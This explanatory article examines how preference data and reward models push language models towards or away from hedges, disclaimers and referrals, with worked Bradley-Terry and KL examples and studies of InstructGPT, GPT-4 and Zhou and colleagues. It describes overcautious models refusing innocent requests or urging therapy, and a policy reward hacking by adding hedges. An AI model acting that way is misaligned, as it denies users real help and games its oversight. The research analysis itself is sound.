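# Hedges and disclaimers in the rewards that train language models

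## What hedges and disclaimers are, and how a reward can favour them

A hedge is a phrase that lowers a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "I think" or "possibly". Chatbots use hedges, and they also add disclaimers, such as "I am not a doctor" or "please see a professional". How often they do either depends in part on training. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further against a score that stands in for human judgement, and phrasing that raises the score becomes more common in the model's answers.

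Rewards favour caution in some cases and penalise it in others. Between 2022 and late 2026, scores learned from human choices mostly fell when an answer expressed doubt, as did grades from other language models. Medical grading schemes, however, often reward advice to see a doctor. The direction of the effect therefore has to be checked case by case, taking into account which kind of phrase each study counted.

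### One question in seven styles

Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics will cure a cold. They won't, because viruses cause colds. A chatbot can add different hedges or disclaimers to that fact, or withhold it.

| Style | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | Antibiotics do not cure colds. |
| Hedge | I think antibiotics probably won't cure a cold. |
| Strengthener | I'm certain that antibiotics do not cure colds. |
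| Credential disclaimer | I am not a doctor. Antibiotics do not cure colds. |
| Referral | Antibiotics do not cure colds. Talk to your doctor about your symptoms. |
| Verbalized confidence | Antibiotics do not cure colds. Confidence: 95%. |
| Abstention | I don't know whether antibiotics cure colds. |

Hedges and strengtheners are both called epistemic markers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) call hedges "weakeners" in *Relying on the Unreliable*. A plain answer has neither kind of marker.

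In conversation, a hedge can convey how unsure the speaker is. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) reports an experiment in which listeners judged remarks like "I think it was a mug" to be less certain, and their judgements correlated with how unsure the speakers rated themselves. People also hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to avoid blame for being wrong, according to the survey of linguistics research in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). Hedging words are also imprecise. People use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Percentages seem more precise, but speakers round those too.

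A credential disclaimer describes the speaker and doesn't weaken the claim about antibiotics. It is equally true whether the chatbot's answer is right or wrong. A referral tells the user what to do next, and an abstention makes no claim. Some papers call both credential disclaimers and referrals "disclaimers", although a reward can treat the two quite differently.

Automatic counts need the same care. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which presents a method for auditing language models, uses one measure to count hedges and another to detect disclaimers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) distinguishes between escalation, hard refusal and safe abstention in clinical answers. Word lists can also mislabel terms. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) merged two earlier lists into a lexicon of 536 "hedging" terms,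 but its reviewers marked only 386 of them as pushing a sentence towards uncertainty. Another 46, including "definitely", push towards certainty, and the remaining 104 do neither. A raw count using the full list would therefore record "definitely" as a hedge.

Most tests use the plain answer as the baseline, but readers don't take it as neutral. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people obscure questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up themselves. People relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings like "I'm certain". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. So a reward that removes hedges leaves answers that sound confident.

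### From a mild preference to a habit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known way of training against a score, starts from preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, usually a language model refitted to output a single number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the scores r of answers A and B to the chance that a rater picks A:

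P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of half a point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 62%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as likely as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over the pairs. The formula has no term for hedges, but if rejected answers happen to contain more of them, a lower score for "I'm not sure" is one way to fit the data.

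Only differences between scores matter, because adding ten points to every answer's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A negative score for a hedged answer is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of the plain version.

The next step trains the policy, which is the language model that will actually answer users. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what happens if this step maximises reward and nothing else: the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. A hedge worth a thousandth of a point would then turn up in every answer. In practice, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

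objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving them. This objective has an exact optimum, which Korbak and colleagues give as:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

In an idealised case, every plain answer has a hedged version with the same content, the hedged version's score differs from the plain answer's by the same amount Δ each time, and the starting model produces the hedged version 5% of the time in each pair. Dividing the formula for the hedged version by the formula for the plain answer cancels Z and the part of the reward that the two share, so training multiplies the odds of hedging by exp(Δ/β).

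With Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is e^5, or about 148. Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by this factor gives roughly 7.8 to 1, so hedging rises from 5% of answers to 89%. With Δ = −0.5, it falls to about one answer in 2,800. Half a point is a mild preference, equivalent to raters picking the hedged version of an answer 62% of the time. The effect is large because the penalty on drift is small. At β = 1, the same half point would raise hedging from 5% to only 8%.

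The result depends heavily on those assumptions. Real answers don't come in exactly matched pairs, Δ varies from question to question, and a training run can stop well short of the optimum. The example is better for showing which way a reward difference shifts a model, and how large an effect a small difference can have, than for predicting the outcome of training.

The same algebra holds when r doesn't come from a reward model. It may come from an AI judge, a language model that developers prompt to grade or compare answers. It may also be a rubric reward, where an AI judge checks an answer against a list of weighted criteria and adds up the points. Whatever the source, a policy can raise its reward by adding "I'm not sure" to everything while its answers get no better. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what it was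 meant to measure.

### Isolating the hedge

Since Δ compares two versions of one answer, the direct way to measure it is with a paired edit, which means scoring an answer, adding or removing the hedge, and scoring it again. It takes less work to compare the average score of existing answers that have hedges with the average of those that don't. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain that this fails even with unlimited data, because the comparison also picks up every other difference between the two groups.

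Answers with more hedges can also differ from their rivals in many other ways. In one set of preference pairs in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models, the chosen answer was more polite, but it was also 29% longer and had 37% more hedges. Longer answers often win comparisons because of their length alone. *Preferred, Not Safer* found that winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer than losing ones. Hedges could therefore seem to be favoured in raw data even if every rater disliked them.

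Difficulty has the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, mostly with prompts that asked for expressions of certainty or step-by-step reasoning. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. A score that measured only correctness would therefore seem to punish hedging. Topic matters too. Ulmer and colleagues found that the frequency of epistemic markers depends heavily on the kind of text, and they cite evidence that people hedge more when the consequences are serious. The raw correlation between hedging and reward could be positive or negative, depending on which of these factors is strongest in the data. *BiasReducer* (2026), which aims to correct reward models, accordingly defines hedging bias as a preference tied to cautious language regardless of the answer's quality.

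Reber and colleagues define a feature's effect on reward as an average treatment effect, the expected value of R(prompt, answer with the feature) − R(prompt, answer without it), with all else fixed. Holding all else fixed is hard because researchers usually ask a language model to do the editing, and it changes other things too. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had a model rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but the rewriter had also fixed the typos. When they had it rewrite the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, which suggests that the opening letter had not caused the rise. They therefore compare the first rewrite with the second, so that both versions include the rewriter's other changes. With this method, the extra reward that long answers appeared to earn shrank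 considerably.

The remedy assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions, which may not be true for hedges. A rewriter asked to make an answer sound less sure could also drop a dosage or blur a diagnosis, and we wouldn't expect the reverse edit to restore the detail. Vagueness is different from hedging, since "exercise supports health" is vague but expresses no doubt. A fixed template avoids the problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compares "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", using the same answer in both. However, this tests only one phrase in one position, and the hedged version is still a few words longer.

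Training experiments also have trouble separating hedging from other features of an answer. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes an attempt to shorten a model's answers while keeping their hedges and clarifying questions. Short answers that keep a question tend to end with it, and 15.2% of the new training answers ended with a question, compared with 3.1% in the ordinary short-style set. Because hedging and answer endings changed together, the experiment could not show which one mattered.

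A clean paired edit can either add a hedge to a plain answer or delete one from a hedged answer, and Reber and colleagues warn that the two effects can differ substantially. There is also more than one way to summarise the results. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, report how often the edited answer wins, which they call skew, whereas an average treatment effect measures the average change in reward. A reward model could penalise hedges slightly in 95% of pairs, or heavily in a few, and the exp(Δ/β) formula would treat those two cases very differently.

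### When doubt deserves a reward

A nonzero Δ is not automatically a fault. Doubt is useful when it goes with answers that are likely to be wrong, and the standard word for that match is calibration: agreement between expressed confidence and how often the answers are correct. Of all the answers a calibrated model gives at 45% confidence, 45 in 100 should be right. The usual summary of the misses is expected calibration error. Sort N answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

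ECE = Σ (answers in bin / N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Say a chatbot gives 100 medical answers. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It states 60% on the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A low error doesn't prove much by itself, because this chatbot could reach zero by stating 69%, its overall accuracy, on every answer, and users then couldn't tell the good answers from the bad. For hedges in words, Ulmer and colleagues use a different statistic, Yule's Y. It equals 1 when strengtheners appear only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, and −1 when the pattern is reversed.

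What should a reward model do, then? Fein and colleagues propose an ordering for any reward model competent at the task in question, one that all five of the models they tested broke by favouring direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. From highest score to lowest, with ties allowed, and with the cold as the example:

1. correct and direct: "Antibiotics do not cure colds."
2. correct and hedged: "I'm not sure, but I think antibiotics do not cure colds."
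3. wrong and hedged: "I'm not sure, but I think antibiotics cure colds."
4. wrong and direct: "Antibiotics cure colds."

They apply the same rule to verbalized confidence, where a higher stated level should win only if the answer is correct.

The ordering means that Δ can't be positive for right answers or negative for wrong ones. A reward model that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for hedging, regardless of correctness, can meet both conditions only if that amount is zero. In the worked example, a fixed bonus leads to hedges on 89% of right answers and 89% of wrong ones, so a hedge no longer helps the reader tell them apart.

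The size of a hedge's effect on the reward matters as well as its sign. Suppose a hedge lowers the reward by a points on a right answer and raises it by b points on a wrong one. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, hedging raises the average reward when (1 − p) × b exceeds p × a, or when p is below b / (a + b). If a and b are equal, the cut-off is 50%. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the cut-off is 80%, so plain answers earn a higher average reward only where the policy is right more than 80% of the time.

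People are good at judging when to rely on an answer if hedges follow this pattern. Zhou and colleagues ran a game in which relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. When strengtheners came only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, players made the correct choice 97% of the time over 50 rounds. Another group, which saw five wrong answers stated confidently in the first 20 rounds, averaged 76% in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, when the markers were accurate.

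The ordering requires someone to know which answers are correct, and Fein and colleagues mostly kept to questions where that is possible. Contested questions may have no correct answer to check. For such topics, *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* instead sets 67% as the minimum rate at which a well-calibrated model should hedge. Referrals fit the ordering even less well, because "See a doctor" can be excellent advice even after a correct answer, and its value depends on how ill the user might be.

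## InstructGPT and what developers have told raters about caution

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early report of a language model that hedged too much. It describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, which could "overly hedge". When asked a simple question, the model sometimes said there was no one answer and listed several, even when one was fairly clear. The researchers thought the hedging came partly from their own instructions to raters.

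### The cannonball and the pumpkin

Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. They think the pumpkin would probably explode. InstructGPT's 97-word answer begins with the claim that too many factors are involved to predict the result accurately. It then lists some of them, including the material the pumpkin is made of and the distance between ball and pumpkin at the moment of impact. That distance is irrelevant because it is always zero. Only the last sentence covers outcomes: the ball might knock the pumpkin to the ground, crack it or obliterate it, with the likely outcome listed last.

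GPT-3 did worse, answering that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in because pumpkins are strong magnets. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers hadn't given GPT-3 a prompt that sets it up to answer questions. They also chose the pumpkin question to illustrate the problem, although they didn't search InstructGPT's answers for a bad one.

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging arose "partly because we instruct labelers to reward epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. About 40 contractors did the labelling. For each of some 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers, and the reward model learned from the rankings. If the contractors took humility to mean hedging, the reward model could have learned to score hedged answers higher.

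Even a slight preference for hedges among raters might have been enough to make InstructGPT hedge often. Its β, which sets the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, was 0.02, a fifth of the value in the earlier worked example. At that setting, a reward bonus of 0.1 points for hedging would be enough to raise it from 5% of answers to 89%. A bonus of that size corresponds to raters picking the hedged version 52.5% of the time. The real run may not have gone that far, and it included an extra term that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary text well.

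All of this is still a suspicion. The researchers noticed the hedging while using the model, and they report no count of it. They had labelers record twelve things about each answer, from overall quality to whether it expressed a moral judgement, but hedging wasn't one of them. They also didn't run an ablation, an experiment that removes one suspected cause to see what changes. Here that would have meant collecting rankings without the humility instruction, training a second model on them and checking whether it hedged less. A paired edit, scoring the pumpkin answer with and without its opening sentence, would have taken less work.

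Other causes could have produced the same text. Raters who like thorough-looking answers would also favour a long list of factors. The contractors also wrote demonstrations for the model to imitate before the reward model was used, so some of the hedging could have come from those. The researchers' other example of a simple mistake sounds much like the pumpkin answer. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was "no clear answer" and described what "some experts believe". Ouyang and colleagues attributed that answer to a shortage of training questions with false premises. The two failures may have separate causes, but the same habit of phrasing could explain much of both.

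The labeling instructions printed in the InstructGPT paper don't settle what raters were told about caution. The excerpt comes from the final evaluations, in which labelers prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, whereas during training they had prioritized helpfulness. The excerpt doesn't mention humility, and it discourages one kind of hedge. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise rather than answer "It's not totally clear".

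The training also made the model more truthful. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It was also better at following an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when it wasn't certain. If the humility instruction contributed to these gains, removing it would have reduced them. As a remedy, Ouyang and colleagues proposed having people search for the model's worst answers and adding labelled examples of them to the training data.

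### Too much therapy, too little "I don't know"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a related problem with referrals. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recall that many of their earlier models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy and professional help whenever users expressed "any level of displeasure at all". This made the models much less useful.

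The researchers traced the habit to how they had collected their data. For helpfulness, crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which training then treated as the one to avoid. On prompts meant to provoke, a reply such as "I can't answer that" probably scores very well, and it is easier to learn than being useful. Because the harmlessness conversations continued from the more harmful reply, the data also contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request.

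Bai and colleagues had some measurements to support this. When they tracked the reward separately for the two kinds of prompt, the harmlessness score rose to the top of the range found in the rated data, while the helpfulness score stayed in the ordinary range. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI had for the pumpkin answer, because it includes a change to the training and a result. But it concerns the balance between two broad goals. Bai and colleagues didn't score the same answer with and without "see a therapist", so the referral's own effect on the reward is unknown.

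Some of these referrals were sensible. When asked what to do about feeling depressed, a later version of the model recommended professional help, along with sleep, exercise and time with supportive people. LaMDA, a Google chatbot that Bai and colleagues used for comparison, suggested watching stand-up comedy.

Their reward model also made the opposite mistake, undervaluing admissions of ignorance. They tested it on pairs of answers that researchers had already ranked, and it agreed with the ranking 86% of the time. In three pairs it was confidently wrong, and in all three the better answer admitted ignorance while the worse one was polished and misleading. In the worst case, a question about how US presidential elections work, the reward model strongly preferred a fluent explanation of the Electoral College to an apology for not knowing that suggested trying Google. The explanation put the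 number of electors at 270 instead of 538, and the number needed to win at 250 instead of 270.

People wrote both answers, but the reward model was trained only on text written by language models, which may be why its scores were so wrong. The answers also differ in much more than confidence, since one leaves the question unanswered. The example therefore shows a low score for abstention, but not how much putting "I'm not sure, but" before a real answer would lower its score.

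The instructions given to raters can be only loosely connected to what they reward. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that it was good for the AI to be "appropriately humble" and warned them to be very careful not to reward it for saying something false. But it didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. OpenAI also asked for humility, and believed it got too much hedging.

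### GPT-4's hedges as a safety measure

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a 2023 report on the model's risks, lists "hedging language" among the company's protections against overreliance, which is when users trust a model too much and miss its mistakes. It adds that GPT-4 still tends to hedge, and that this might backfire. Some of OpenAI's early studies suggested that users come to trust the model because it seems cautious. Users might also pay less attention to hedges over time. OpenAI gives no figures for these studies alongside the remark.

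The introduction to *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), a study of how users react to hedging phrases, also mentions the risk that these phrases could make a system look more trustworthy than it is. But in a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and reported by UC Irvine (2025), people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models, and uncertainty phrasing helped them judge it better. The capital-cities experiment by Zhou and colleagues points the same way. OpenAI's concern is partly about trust that builds up over long use, though, which a short experiment could easily miss.

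According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI told contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request and used instructions to steer how the model handled sensitive medical and legal questions. The model could still misbehave where the instructions were too vague. An early version became too cautious, refusing innocent requests and "excessively hedging".

OpenAI's main correction was a second reward. A GPT-4 classifier used written rules to sort each answer into a category, which determined the extra reward, so the model could earn points for answering a request known to be safe. OpenAI also rewrote some of the conflicting preference data and weighted the new reward to overcome "undesired preferences" in the reward model. This is an unusually direct admission that a reward model had learned preferences its developer didn't want. However, the sample rules in the card sort answers by whether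 they refuse, give reasons or contain harmful material. They don't check for hedging, so the correction could have reduced refusals without having much effect on hedges like "I'm not sure".

### The rules that developers publish

Since 2024, OpenAI has published a Model Spec, a document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours in the first version. According to that draft, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the company intended researchers and data labelers to use it as guidelines when creating training data. OpenAI hadn't yet used the document in that form, although parts of it came from instructions it had already used.

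Each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can set it aside. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" in the February 2025 version as a guideline, the lowest level. Under the October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), context alone can override a guideline, so a user who obviously wants a blunt answer may not need to ask for one. "Provide information without giving regulated advice" ranked higher in the February list. It had developer-level authority, so a company building a product on the model could lift the rule but an ordinary user couldn't. The GPT-4 card gives medical advice as an example of regulated advice.

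The October edition also justifies expressing uncertainty as a way to limit the damage from errors such as a wrong medication dose. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a further update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises, the problem in the sock question.

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, call it a detailed description of the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, lists calibration among the constitution's honesty properties. A passage quoted in a set of online notes, also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, puts the risk of Claude being "too unhelpful or overly cautious" on a par with the risk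 of it being harmful or dishonest. A model that sent every unhappy user to a therapist would fail that standard, and so, presumably, would one that attached caveats to answers it had no reason to doubt. Hedging an uncertain claim would count as calibration. Anthropic leaves the model to draw much of this line itself, and its *Claude’s new constitution* describes the central aim as an agent with the skill and judgement to handle real decisions.

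Neither company's document shows how hedges were scored in training. OpenAI states that it trains its models to follow the Spec and that they don't yet fully do so. Askell and colleagues write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training. But a sentence in a document affects the reward only through the people or programs that apply it. Raters can overlook it, as Anthropic's did with the broken links, or apply it too strongly, as OpenAI suspected its own raters had. The connection is more direct for Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose written grading rules go straight to an AI judge. Researchers who tested reward models on hedged answers in 2024 found that hedging lowered the score, whatever developers had written about humility.

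Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe how OpenAI tests whether its models comply with the Model Spec. They wrote 596 prompts with the help of language models and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each response from 1 to 7, counting a 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%, although some of that rise is expected because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. The prompts cover 225 points, with fewer than three prompts per point on average, so a score for expressing uncertainty alone would rest on very few prompts. Even a reliable score would measure only how the finished model behaves, and couldn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the demonstrations the model had learned to imitate.

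## The 2024 study that found a penalty on expressed doubt

OpenAI suspected that its raters had taught InstructGPT to hedge. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view, that raters penalize expressed doubt and models learn to avoid it. They counted hedges in chatbot answers and in preference data, scored hedging phrases with a public reward model, and compared models before and after preference training. The results mostly agree, but some are much stronger than others, and the most striking number comes from the most unusual test.

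### Nine chatbots asked how sure they were

The study started by testing nine chatbots that were publicly available in 2023: three from OpenAI, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. Each answered 284 multiple-choice questions under 49 prompts, for about 125,000 queries in all. The researchers read answers to collect the phrases the models used, and wrote pattern-matching rules to find them automatically. They repeated this six times, until hand checks showed the rules were more than 90% accurate. The final list had 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges.

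The models used an epistemic marker in 5% of answers when given only the question. Asking them to reason step by step raised that to 16%, and asking them to express their confidence raised it to 65%. Models can also fail to express doubt outside exam questions. Ulmer and colleagues cite a Columbia Journalism Review test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from snippets. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

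Across all the prompts except the bare question, 20% of answers contained strengtheners and 14% contained hedges. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than hedges, while the smallest LLaMA-2 and Claude Instant used more hedges than strengtheners. Many other answers contained phrases that the researchers placed between the two categories.

The markers carried some information, since answers with strengtheners were right more often than hedged ones (53% against 32%). But 47% of the answers with strengtheners were wrong, which is too many for wording like "I'm certain".

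The gap between 53% and 32% may understate how well the models could signal whether an answer was right. Eight of the 49 prompts steered the models towards certainty and eight towards uncertainty, so some markers followed the instruction and had little to do with how hard the question was. The list of hedges also includes "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which appeared 1,931 times, and "I don't know", which appeared 804 times. Both look more like abstentions. If some of those answers picked no option and were counted as wrong, the hedged answers that did pick one were right more than 32% of the time.

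### The trivia game with Marvin

To find out how users respond to these phrases, Zhou and colleagues invented a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. In the first version, the capital-cities experiment, 25 people each answered 106 questions and relied on answers with plain openings about as often as on answers with confident ones.

People relied on answers with hedged openings 9.5% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely with the wording. It was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% for "Maybe it's", 44% for "I think it's" and 64% for "I'm fairly certain it's". A mild hedge reduces trust in an answer much less than several expressions of doubt do, and the rewards for them could easily differ too.

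Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds each, this time with complete answers and feedback after every choice. When the markers were accurate, players relied on 94% of confident answers and 7% of hedged ones in the early rounds. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and roughly 1%.

The overconfident Marvin stated five wrong answers confidently, and players relied on these 73% of the time. They scored 76% in the first 20 rounds, about the same as if they had taken every marker at face value and made 15 right choices out of 20. The few false claims of certainty also made the honest hedges less useful, since these players relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% in a comparison group, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

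The underconfident Marvin instead hedged five right answers. Players did worse at first, choosing correctly 66% of the time, but then recovered to 98%, while the overconfident Marvin's players reached only 86%. Misplaced hedges seem to do less harm than misplaced confidence, at least over 50 rounds. The groups were small, though, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to avoid spammers, which probably raised all of these scores. The players were all in the United States and answered in English.

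### A reward model scores unfinished sentences

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), a public reward model that other researchers later retested. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses such as "I think it's". They used 183 question-response pairs and 30 phrasings that the nine chatbots had often produced.

| Phrasing | How often people relied on it | Mean reward score |
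|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.3% | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | 89.4% | 0.82 |
| Hedge | 9.5% | −1.86 |

Plain phrasing scores 5.9 points higher than hedged phrasing. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large would mean the plain version wins 99.7% of comparisons. Strengtheners score 2.7 points higher than hedges, which would mean a 94% win rate.

But the responses stopped at "I think it's", before naming a city. People write and rate whole replies, and a reward model trained on them may score fragments erratically. A complete reply such as "I'm not sure, but maybe it's Nouakchott" would at least name a capital, which could raise its score. The fragment contains only the doubt, which could make the penalty look much bigger than it would be in a real answer.

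The missing cities also make it impossible to check whether the penalty depends on the answer being right.

The missing answer can't fully explain the penalty, though. "I'm certain it's" is just as unfinished, yet strengtheners scored 2.7 points higher than hedges on average. The result is decent evidence that this reward model penalizes expressed doubt, but poor evidence of how much.

Zhou and colleagues describe the reward model as biased towards certainty, which doesn't quite fit the scores. People relied on plain openings and strengtheners about equally, but the reward model scored strengtheners 3.2 points lower than plain openings. The scores look more like a preference for answers with no marker at all, with an extra penalty for doubt.

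### Half a percentage point in the preference data

To look for the source of the penalty, Zhou and colleagues searched the reward model's training data for hedges and strengtheners. OpenAssistant had trained the model on four datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, OpenAI's comparisons of WebGPT answers, Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, and a collection by a user called Dahoas. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones.

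These differences are statistically significant but tiny. In 10,000 pairs, about 447 chosen texts and 502 rejected texts would contain a hedge. Hedges were about 12% more common in rejected texts, but strengtheners were also 8% more common in them. Much of the pattern is therefore not specific to doubt.

The researchers also compared pairs of texts with different styles. Plain texts won 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. Hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. These three results are hard to fit on a single scale, because two styles that lose to plain text by the same margin should roughly tie with each other. Each comparison uses different pairs, and the remaining differences in content may partly explain the mismatch.

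The main problem is that the study did not hold content fixed, so raters may have rejected hedged answers because they were wrong, not because they were hedged. The results from the nine chatbots imply that about 17% of wrong answers had hedges, compared with about 10% of right ones. If every pair set a right answer against a wrong one, and raters always picked the right one, hedges would be 70% more common in rejected texts even with no bias against them. If only one pair in five were like this and the others were evenly matched, hedges would be about 11% more common in rejected texts, close to what Zhou and colleagues found.

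That calculation can't show what caused the gap, because preference datasets contain summaries and conversations as well as exam questions. But it does show that the gap could arise without any dislike of hedges. The gap is also reversed in some data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* describes preference pairs in which the chosen answers had more hedges than the rejected ones. And the claim that human annotators are biased against uncertainty is a little too broad for these four datasets. One of them, the Dahoas collection, is synthetic according to its name, so its choices may not be human judgements.

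The reward model's 5.9-point penalty is also too large for the counts in the data to explain by themselves. Even if "9% less often" means nine percentage points, plain text would win about 54.5% of the time, which is a gap of 0.18 points in Bradley-Terry terms. The gap in the reward model's scores was more than 30 times as large. Some of this difference could come from hedges being a small part of most texts in the data and the entire response in the test.

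The right remedy depends on why raters rejected the hedged texts. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more examples with epistemic markers, training annotators to notice their own biases, or swapping the labels on some pairs. They warn that swapping labels could introduce new biases. If raters had rejected many of the hedged texts for being wrong, swapping labels would cause a worse problem by rewarding the errors.

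### Models before and after preference training

For their third line of evidence, Zhou and colleagues compared three OpenAI models at different stages of training: davinci, trained only to predict text; text-davinci-002, fine-tuned on examples of good answers; and text-davinci-003, trained against a reward model. The first two produced more hedges than strengtheners, while text-davinci-003 produced more strengtheners than hedges. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions.

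The reward scores could explain both the 5% figure and the lean towards "I'm certain" when prompted. If plain answers score highest, followed by strengtheners and then hedges, training should make markers rare in ordinary use. When a prompt requires a marker, a plain answer is no longer an option, so a strengthener would score highest. But OpenAI and Meta didn't use OpenAssistant's reward model to train these chatbots, so its scores can only suggest what their own reward models might have favoured.

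The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, either. The davinci model belongs to the GPT-3 generation and the other two to GPT-3.5, and OpenAI could have changed the training data between versions. OpenAI also trained text-davinci-002 partly on model outputs that labelers had given the top rating. Human preferences had therefore already influenced the "before" model, which still leaned towards hedges.

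One possible explanation is that the raters only slightly disliked hedges. Keeping top-rated answers filters out a few hedges, whereas training against a reward model can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency to avoid them. Another is that the two models learned from different examples. The LLaMA-2 comparison uses models from the same generation, but Meta's chat versions had both fine-tuning and preference training, so it can't separate their effects.

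### Did the models pick up the habit from text?

A language model is trained on human writing before any rater sees its answers, and it could learn when to hedge from that writing. Ulmer and colleagues argue that biases in this material shape how models express uncertainty. They think preference training amplifies the bias, so they disagree with Zhou and colleagues more about where the overconfidence starts than about whether rewards matter.

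Early training text doesn't look like an obvious source of overconfidence. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted expressions of certainty and doubt in the Pile, a popular collection of training text, using its posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In answers, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 104 times per million words, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 436 times. In questions, the certain phrases were slightly more common, with 280 appearances per million words against 222. A model that imitated the people answering would hedge a lot, as the base models did.

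Four phrases on one site are a narrow sample, and the phrases don't always express doubt. Of 100 sampled answers containing "I think", 25 used it to give polite instructions or corrections, as in "I think this should work for you". But the count makes it harder to attribute the later confidence to pretraining alone.

Instruction data, the example conversations that developers use for fine-tuning, is a more plausible source. Ulmer and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of four such datasets. Strengtheners outnumbered hedges in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. However, neutral or ambiguous markers were the largest group in every dataset except Aya.

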